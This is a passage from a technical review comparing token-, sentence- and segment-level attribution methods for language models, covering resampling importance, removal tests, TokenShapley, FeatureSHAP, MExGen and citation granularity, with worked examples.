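$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\ \big\|\ p(A \mid S_i)\,\big]$$

where $A$ is the final answer with the original sentence, $A'$ is the answer with an alternative $T_i$, and $\not\approx$ means "differs in meaning from". The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is 0 when they are the same.

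Suppose there are only two possible answers, and the model gets the right one 80% of the time with the original sentence but 40% of the time with one that has a different meaning. The importance is then 0.38. If 70% of the alternatives mean the same as the original and aren't filtered out, the model's accuracy with the alternatives rises from 40% to 68%, and the importance drops to 0.04. But filtering can leave few samples. If the model writes nearly the same sentence in 95 of 100 attempts, only five continuations remain for estimating the effect of a different one.

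Bogdan and colleagues applied the method to a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model. They chose ten maths problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and used one correct and one incorrect solution to each. The sentences that most influenced the final answer typically set out a plan or expressed doubt about an earlier step.

A different definition of importance gave a different result. When the model was stopped after each sentence and made to answer immediately, calculations changed the answer most. Suppose a model decides to check its result by another route and then does the calculation. An immediate answer may change only once the calculation is complete, but resampling credits the decision if the model would nearly always do that calculation after making it. Both measures scored the same sentences, so unit size doesn't explain the difference.

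As a check, Bogdan and colleagues blocked all attention to one sentence at a time and measured how the model's predictions for later sentences changed. The results correlated with those from resampling in 19 of the 20 solutions, but the average correlation was only 0.20. It rose to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. They consider this substantial, since resampling contains random error and includes indirect effects that blocking attention is meant to exclude. Still, a correlation of 0.20 leaves most of the order unexplained, so it is weak support for any particular ranking.

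Resampling fits sentences better than tokens. The solutions averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens, so at 100 continuations each, testing every sentence in an average solution would take about 14,400 continuations, compared with about 421,000 for every token. A replacement token would also often be a synonym or the start of a different phrasing, which makes it hard to decide whether its meaning differs. Bogdan and colleagues argue that sentences are more coherent than tokens and less likely than paragraphs to combine several reasoning steps. That is a good reason to use sentences, but their experiments did not compare the faithfulness of sentence and token scores.

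### How much text each map removes

Deleting a sentence removes more text than deleting a word, which complicates any direct comparison of the two. In the Ana example, deleting "Lima" lowers the log-probability of the answer by 3.0, while deleting the whole sentence "In 2019 she moved to Lima" lowers it by 4.8. If a test deletes one unit from each map, the sentence map scores higher, even though the right evidence is marked in both.

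Counting deleted tokens reverses the result. With the token map, deleting only "Lima" and "moved" produces a fall of 4.8, while the sentence map requires deleting six words. If straight lines connect the measured points and deleting the other four words changes nothing more, the average fall over the first six words is 4.1 for the token map and 2.4 for the sentence map.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues plot their curves against the share of tokens deleted and rank units by score per token, so a shorter unit comes before a longer one with the same score. This is a sensible way to compare maps whose units differ in length, but it favors maps that isolate the important words over maps that mark the whole sentence around them. A better result for sentences on such a test would therefore be stronger evidence than a better result for words.

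Sentence scores could be more faithful if token scores miss repeated evidence. Leave-one-out token scores do this when one sentence mentions Lima twice, because removing either mention leaves the other in place. Deleting tokens in order of score might then remove many irrelevant words before either mention, while deleting sentences in order of score would remove that sentence first.

Equal amounts of text do not make the tests equally hard either. Scattered deletions disturb the model more than deleting one sentence of the same length, as Rychener and colleagues found with BERT, so they may lower the target score more even when the words are irrelevant. The remedy is to subtract the fall from random deletions of the same kind and amount:

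$$\text{gain} = \text{fall from top-scored units} - \text{fall from random units}$$

Suppose deleting the top-scoring words, up to 10% of the text, lowers the log-probability by 3.0, while deleting the same share of random words lowers it by 1.5. For sentences, the drops are 2.4 and 0.4. Deleting the top words causes a larger drop than deleting the top sentences, but the sentence scores improve more on random deletion, by 2.0 compared with 1.5.

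### Broken text and retained text

Replacing text instead of deleting it doesn't necessarily make the input more natural. The end-of-text tokens that Walker and Ewetz use as replacements normally mark the end of a document, so a row of them in the middle of a maths problem is unusual. Monteiro Paes and colleagues had BERT fill the gaps with other words that fit the sentence, but found no measurable benefit over a fixed replacement such as an empty string.

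Deleting whole sentences leaves more grammatical text than deleting single tokens, which may make removal scores more faithful. It may also make the removal test used to evaluate those scores more reliable. If sentence-level scores do better on a test that deletes sentences, the scores may be more faithful, or the test may disturb the model less.

The random-blanking test favours maps with high average scores, as described earlier. Huang and Chan measured the effect of this bias on film reviews, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Random scores preserved the original prediction better than integrated gradients did (0.132 against 0.089), but they kept about 80 words on average, compared with about 18 for integrated gradients.

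Their correction raises every score to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the average equals a target share $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

Here $s_i$ is the score of token $i$, between 0 and 1, and $m$ is the number of tokens. For example, two tokens with scores of 0.8 and 0.4 average 0.6. With $\alpha = 2$, the scores become 0.64 and 0.16, and the average drops to 0.4. After this correction, integrated gradients did better than random scores on the same reviews, by 0.585 to 0.551, averaged over a range of target shares.

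Huang and Chan compared only token-level methods, but the same bias would affect a comparison between tokens and segments. Segments differ in length, so the correction would have to weight each one by its number of tokens $n_j$:

$$\frac{\sum_j n_j s_j^{\alpha}}{\sum_j n_j} = \pi$$

Even this equalises only the average amount of text kept. If each unit of the earlier prompt of 2,000 tokens in 80 sentences is kept with probability one half, 1,000 tokens remain on average, whether the units are tokens or sentences. The typical deviation is $\sqrt{2000 \times 0.25} \approx 22$ tokens when the units are tokens, but $25\sqrt{80 \times 0.25} \approx 112$ tokens when they are sentences. If the target score falls sharply once too little text remains, this difference alone could change the result. Keeping a fixed number of tokens in every copy would avoid the problem.

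Token-level tests also seem uninformative when they remove most of the text. Huang and Chan found that attribution methods generally beat random scores only when more than half of the words remained. They could not tell whether the model needed the surrounding words as context or whether the methods had ranked the most important words wrongly. Keeping whole sentences could help separate these explanations, since the remaining words would keep their immediate context.

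### What a fair test would hold fixed

A fair test would change only the size of the units. The model, prompts, outputs, target score, attribution method and way of removing text would stay the same. For example, the test would compare a regression on words with a regression on sentences, not with integrated gradients.

The researchers should compare sentence and token attribution with two settings for the number of model runs. The first should give both methods the same total number of runs, which is the relevant comparison for a user with a limited budget. Sentences have an advantage in this setting because the method has fewer scores to estimate. To test whether sentences are more faithful apart from this advantage, the second setting should give each method enough runs that further ones hardly change its scores.

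Researchers should then test both maps on the same deletions. For the 80-sentence prompt, they could create new copies, some with random words missing and others with random sentences missing, always deleting the same number of tokens. Each map's predicted fall in the target score for a copy would be the sum of its scores for the deleted text. Word scores can be added up to cover whole sentences, but to predict the effect of deleting words from a sentence map, researchers would have to divide each sentence's score among its words, for instance equally.

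If the word map is better at predicting word deletions and the sentence map is better at predicting sentence deletions, the result mainly reflects how closely each method resembles its test. If the word map predicts sentence deletions as well as the sentence map does, scoring whole sentences saves model runs but does not make the scores more faithful. Scoring sentences would have a real advantage if the sentence map still predicted sentence deletions better after both methods had enough runs. The most likely reason would be interactions between words in the same sentence, which a sum of word scores can miss.

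Researchers could test attributions without relying on removal scores by inserting invented facts that the model cannot know from training, and confirming that changing a fact changes the answer. Some facts should depend on a single name, some on a phrase and some on two separate sentences. The best unit may well differ between these cases, and an average over all of them would hide that. Repeating the test with slightly different sentence boundaries would show whether an advantage for sentences depends on exactly where the text is split.

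## What segments hide, and refining from sentences to words

Suppose a medical note contains the sentence "The patient has no known allergy to penicillin", and a model given the note advises against penicillin. A sentence map would highlight this sentence because the advice depends on it, but the map would look just as sensible if the model had not used the word "no". A word map could reveal the error. If "penicillin" and "allergy" have high scores and "no" scores about zero, the negation probably didn't affect the advice.

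A sentence score can also hide opposing effects within the sentence. Suppose a model labels the review "The acting is superb, but the plot is a mess" as "Positive". Removing the first clause lowers the log-probability of the label by 2.0, and removing the second raises it by 1.9. If the effects add up, the whole sentence scores 0.1, about the same as a sentence on the film's running time. Such cancellation is more likely in larger units because they contain more material.

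### Tracing one keyword

Someone checking an answer may want the source of a single number or name in it. *TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for finding it. In the paper's example, a model recommends a drug and mentions both "migraine frequency" and "liver toxicity". A single source sentence shown for the whole recommendation may cover the benefit and leave out the risk.

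TokenShapley stores each context token with a vector that represents the words before it. To trace a word in the response, it computes a similar vector from the question and the response up to that word. It then finds the context token whose preceding words match best. The payoff is 1 if that token is the same as the word in the response and 0 otherwise, and Shapley values divide this payoff among the context tokens.

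For the response "Ana lives in Lima", suppose only "Lima" and "Oslo" in the context have similar words before them. If "Lima" is the better match, it scores 1 and "Oslo" scores 0. If "Oslo" is the better match, "Lima" can produce a payoff only when "Oslo" is absent, so "Lima" scores 0.5 and "Oslo" scores −0.5.

The method computes exact Shapley values without running the language model on altered prompts, so it measures whether the context contains the same word in similar surroundings, not whether the model relied on that word. Even if the answer came from the model's training, the matching word could still get a high score.

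Xiao and colleagues report an accuracy gain of 11 to 23%. The table shows the percentage of keywords that each method traced to the correct passage on two human-labeled benchmarks. The rival method compares the model's internal vectors for the response and the context.

| Benchmark and method | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Yi-6B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| QuoteSum, rival as rerun | 83.9 | 80.7 | 75.6 |
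| QuoteSum, rival as first published | – | 90.0 | 89.2 |
| QuoteSum, TokenShapley | 92.5 | 92.2 | 91.3 |
| Verifiability-Granular, rival as rerun | 70.8 | 71.3 | 61.5 |
| Verifiability-Granular, rival as first published | – | 77.7 | 77.6 |
| Verifiability-Granular, TokenShapley | 82.2 | 84.8 | 84.8 |

The gain of 11 to 23 percentage points matches the results on Verifiability-Granular when the baseline is Xiao and colleagues' own rerun of the rival. Over the rival's published results, the gain is about 7 points on that benchmark and 2 on QuoteSum.

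TokenShapley did little or no better than ContextCite, the sentence-level regression, on the other two benchmarks. One tests lookup of the value paired with a key in a list of random pairs. Both methods found every value, but a plain text search would too. On Natural Questions, a set of questions about Wikipedia pages, TokenShapley's top five sentences had an F1 score of 0.417, compared with 0.412 for ContextCite with 256 removals.

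Xiao and colleagues also ran a removal test on news summaries. Deleting the sentences that ContextCite had ranked highest, based on 64 removals, lowered the log-probability of Llama's summaries by 1.38, compared with 1.01 for TokenShapley. This test favours ContextCite because ContextCite estimates the effect of removals, but it is the only one of the five tests that measures influence on the model.

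The correct answer in both keyword benchmarks is a passage, so they test whether a method can explain one word of the response, but not whether it can find the decisive word in the prompt. Sentence removal can also explain one word if the target score is the log-probability of "Lima" alone. Xiao and colleagues did not test ContextCite on either benchmark.

### Requirements and blocks of code

Programmers usually think of a prompt as a list of requirements and a program as a series of statements. In *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks*, Vitale, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) compute Shapley values for these parts. Their method, FeatureSHAP, removes parts of the prompt, has the model write a new output and measures how similar it is to the original output. TokenSHAP does the same with single tokens. They compared the two methods on writing code from a description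 and describing existing code.

Vitale and colleagues inserted an irrelevant sentence into each prompt, such as one about zebras finding their way through caves by sonar. They kept only the prompts whose output stayed exactly the same, and measured the inserted sentence's share of the total score. For TokenSHAP, they added up the scores of the sentence's tokens. In a harder version, the inserted text came from another prompt in the same benchmark. The table gives the range of average shares across four models.

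| Task and inserted text | FeatureSHAP | TokenSHAP | Random scores |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Writing code, nonsense | 1.0–2.9% | 4.4–10.2% | 16.1–18.0% |
| Writing code, text from another prompt | 0.9–2.5% | 6.7–10.7% | 14.6–17.0% |
| Describing code, nonsense | 1.7–4.9% | 4.1–9.7% | 17.3–19.4% |
| Describing code, text from another prompt | 1.7–3.5% | 4.9–12.3% | 16.3–19.0% |

FeatureSHAP gave the irrelevant text a lower score in every comparison, but the test suits a method that removes whole parts. Removing only the inserted sentence restores the original prompt, which is already known to produce the same output. TokenSHAP can remove some words of the sentence and leave the rest, and the researchers did not check whether these fragments changed the output. The two methods may also have used different target scores. FeatureSHAP compares outputs with measures designed for code or for meaning,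 while TokenSHAP originally used word frequencies.

The way a prompt is divided can itself be unstable. Vitale and colleagues used a language model to divide written descriptions into requirements, and ran it ten times on each description. On average, the most common division appeared in 86% of the runs, but for the least stable description it appeared in only 20%. A second explanation of the same prompt may therefore score different units.

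In a survey, 37 people, nearly half of them doctoral students, rated six FeatureSHAP maps. The median rating was 4 out of 5 for both faithfulness and usefulness. The survey included no token maps, so it can't show which kind of map helps programmers more.

### From whole texts to single words

A map can use different units in different places. Research on hierarchical explanations, which score words together with the phrases that contain them, began with classifiers. ACD, by Singh, Murdoch and Yu (2019), starts with single words and joins them into larger groups. SOC, by Jin and colleagues (2020), scores a phrase by masking it while varying the words around it. HEDGE, by Chen, Zheng and Ji (2020), starts with the whole text and divides it into smaller and smaller parts.

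Starting with the whole text is more practical for long inputs, as Monteiro Paes and colleagues point out, but HEDGE's scores are defined only for classifiers. Hierarchical perturbation applies a similar idea to images, masking large regions first and then testing smaller areas within those that affected the output.

MExGen, the framework by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, brings this approach to generated text. It first scores every sentence, then rescales the scores so that the lowest becomes −1 and the highest becomes 1:

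$$\psi_s = 2\,\frac{\phi_s - \min \phi}{\max \phi - \min \phi} - 1$$

Here $\phi_s$ is the score of sentence $s$ and $\psi_s$ is its rescaled score. MExGen splits a sentence only if $\psi_s$ reaches a chosen threshold and the sentence is among the $k$ highest-scoring ones. It then computes new scores for the resulting mix of whole sentences and smaller units.

For news summaries by the small model DistilBART, Monteiro Paes and colleagues set $k$ to 3 and the threshold to about 1/3, so a sentence was split only if it scored at least about two-thirds of the way from the lowest score to the highest. For larger models, they split the top quarter of the sentences and used no threshold. In both cases, they split sentences into phrases of up to ten words. For questions about a paragraph, they split only the top sentence, into words.

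Suppose leave-one-out gives the four sentences about Ana scores of 0.3, 0, 4.8 and 0.1. The rescaled scores are −0.88, −1, 1 and −0.96, so MExGen splits only the third sentence, "In 2019 she moved to Lima". The second round scores the other three sentences and these six words. "Lima" gets 3.0 and "moved" gets 1.0, as they would in a full token map.

The reduction in removals is much larger for long prompts. With 80 sentences of 25 tokens each, the first round takes 80 removals. If MExGen then splits the three top-scoring sentences into tokens, the second round has 77 sentences and 75 tokens, or 152 units. The total is 232 removals, compared with 2,000 for a full token map. Leave-one-out takes only 155, because the scores of the 77 whole sentences do not change between rounds.

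In general, splitting $k$ of $n$ sentences with $m$ tokens each takes

$$n + (n - k) + km$$

removals. The saving therefore depends on splitting few sentences. If MExGen split the top quarter of the 80 sentences into tokens, it would need 640 removals, about a third of the full number.

### When refinement misses the evidence

Refinement can miss important words because a low-scoring sentence may contain them. Monteiro Paes and colleagues compare refinement to a binary search, which finds an item in a sorted list by repeatedly discarding half of it. But in a binary search, the order guarantees that the item isn't in the discarded half, while a sentence's low score doesn't guarantee that its words are unimportant.

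For example, if a fifth sentence repeats that Ana lives in Lima, leave-one-out gives both sentences about Lima a score of 0. The highest score is then 0.3, for "Ana was born in Oslo", which supplies her name. MExGen would split that sentence and leave both sentences about Lima whole, so the final map would show the wrong sentence in detail.

MExGen's other scoring methods do not reliably solve this problem. C-LIME removes up to three sentences at once, and with 80 sentences it uses about 800 altered copies. Even if every copy lacked three sentences, any given pair would be missing together from fewer than one copy on average. L-SHAP removes a sentence only together with close neighbours, at most two positions away in these experiments. For the larger models, Monteiro Paes and colleagues used only leave-one-out to choose which sentences to split.

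A regression based on removing a random half of the sentences would find a fact stated twice, though the scores shrink quickly as the fact is repeated more often. Another option is to remove together all sentences that state the same fact, but a person or another program must first recognise the repetition.

Random removal does not help when the effects of different parts of a sentence cancel out. The review sentence about superb acting and a messy plot scores 0.1 however many other sentences are missing, as long as effects are additive and each copy keeps or removes the sentence whole. Splitting it at "but" before the first round would separate the two effects. Splitting a few low-scoring sentences could also show how often this happens in a given text.

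The opposite error occurs when no sentence matters, as with the question about the capital of France. Rescaling still turns the highest score into 1, so at least one sentence passes any threshold. Requiring a minimum score in the original units, such as a fall of 0.5 in log-probability, would prevent this.

### What readers prefer

Monteiro Paes and colleagues also asked the 88 practitioners in their user study which level of detail they preferred. For each of two summaries, each participant compared two coloured versions of the source article. One coloured whole sentences, and the other also coloured phrases within a few high-scoring sentences. Participants chose the mixed version 56.2% of the time and the sentence version 43.8%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

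The question was about preference, so the result does not show which version helps people find errors. Since opinion was so evenly divided, it may be best to show sentences first and let readers split the ones they want to examine, as MExGen already does. This approach would also help with repeated facts, since a reader may notice a relevant sentence that scored zero.

### How much text a model should cite

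A related debate concerns the citations that models write into their answers. Many benchmarks require models to cite single sentences, because a short citation should be easier to check. In *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this with four models of 8 to 120 billion parameters and 585 questions about long documents. They divided each document into blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 sentences and asked the models to cite blocks by number.

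Another language model judged the citations. Precision was the share of cited blocks that contained relevant information, and recall measured whether all the cited blocks together supported the statement. Wang and colleagues combined the two into an F1 score and compared only statements that cited similar amounts of text. The smallest available block was never the best in any of the 16 combinations of model and amount of text. Blocks of four to eight sentences did best in 12, and larger blocks did best in the other four. Overall, answer accuracy changed little, by between −2.3% and +4.4%.

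The precision measure favours large blocks. If a model cites a block of eight sentences and only one of them is relevant, its precision is 1. If it cites the same eight sentences separately, its precision is 1/8. Wang and colleagues reply that recall, which does not have this bias, peaked before the largest available block in 15 of the 16 combinations. This is good evidence that blocks can be too large, but weaker evidence against single sentences, because the bias could still explain much of the rise in F1 from one sentence to eight.

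Matching statements by how much text they cite also creates a problem. For Llama-3.3-70B, among statements that cited 8 to 15 sentences, F1 was 0.37 with single-sentence citations and 0.67 with blocks of eight. The statements with single-sentence citations had about ten citations each. Those with blocks cited 8.0 sentences on average, so nearly all of them had just one citation. A statement for which a model gives ten separate citations may be harder to support.

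Citations also don't measure influence, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether a model reasoned from the cited text or attached the citation afterwards. Their results therefore don't show whether sentence scores are faithful.

They matter more for how people read a map. In one of the paper's examples, a sentence names a man, Alberic III, and the sentences around it give the family relationship needed to support the answer. A reader who sees only the highlighted sentence may be unable to check the claim, even if the attribution is correct. Showing the neighbouring sentences would help without changing which unit is scored. Wang and colleagues did not measure how easily people could check the different citations.

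### Choosing a unit

The best unit depends on what the reader wants to find out.

| Question | Unit to score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Which retrieved document did the answer depend on? | Document | There are few units, and facts repeated within a document count together. |
| Which part of a long text should a person check first? | Sentence | Removal is affordable, and a person can read the result with its neighbours. |
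| What decided the verdict on a review? | Clause or phrase | The evidence is spread over many words, but whole sentences can hide opposing opinions. |
| Which instruction shaped a program? | Requirement | A programmer can change or delete it as a unit. |
| Which name, number or negation mattered? | Word, within the sentences already found | Sentence scores cannot separate the words, and scoring every word is expensive. |
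| Does the model give weight to punctuation or start markers? | Token | Larger units combine these tokens with ordinary text. |

When a reader already suspects a particular word, editing it and running the model once more takes less computation than producing any attribution map. If changing "no known allergy" to "a known allergy" in the medical note hardly affects the probability of the advice against penicillin, the model probably wasn't using the negation.
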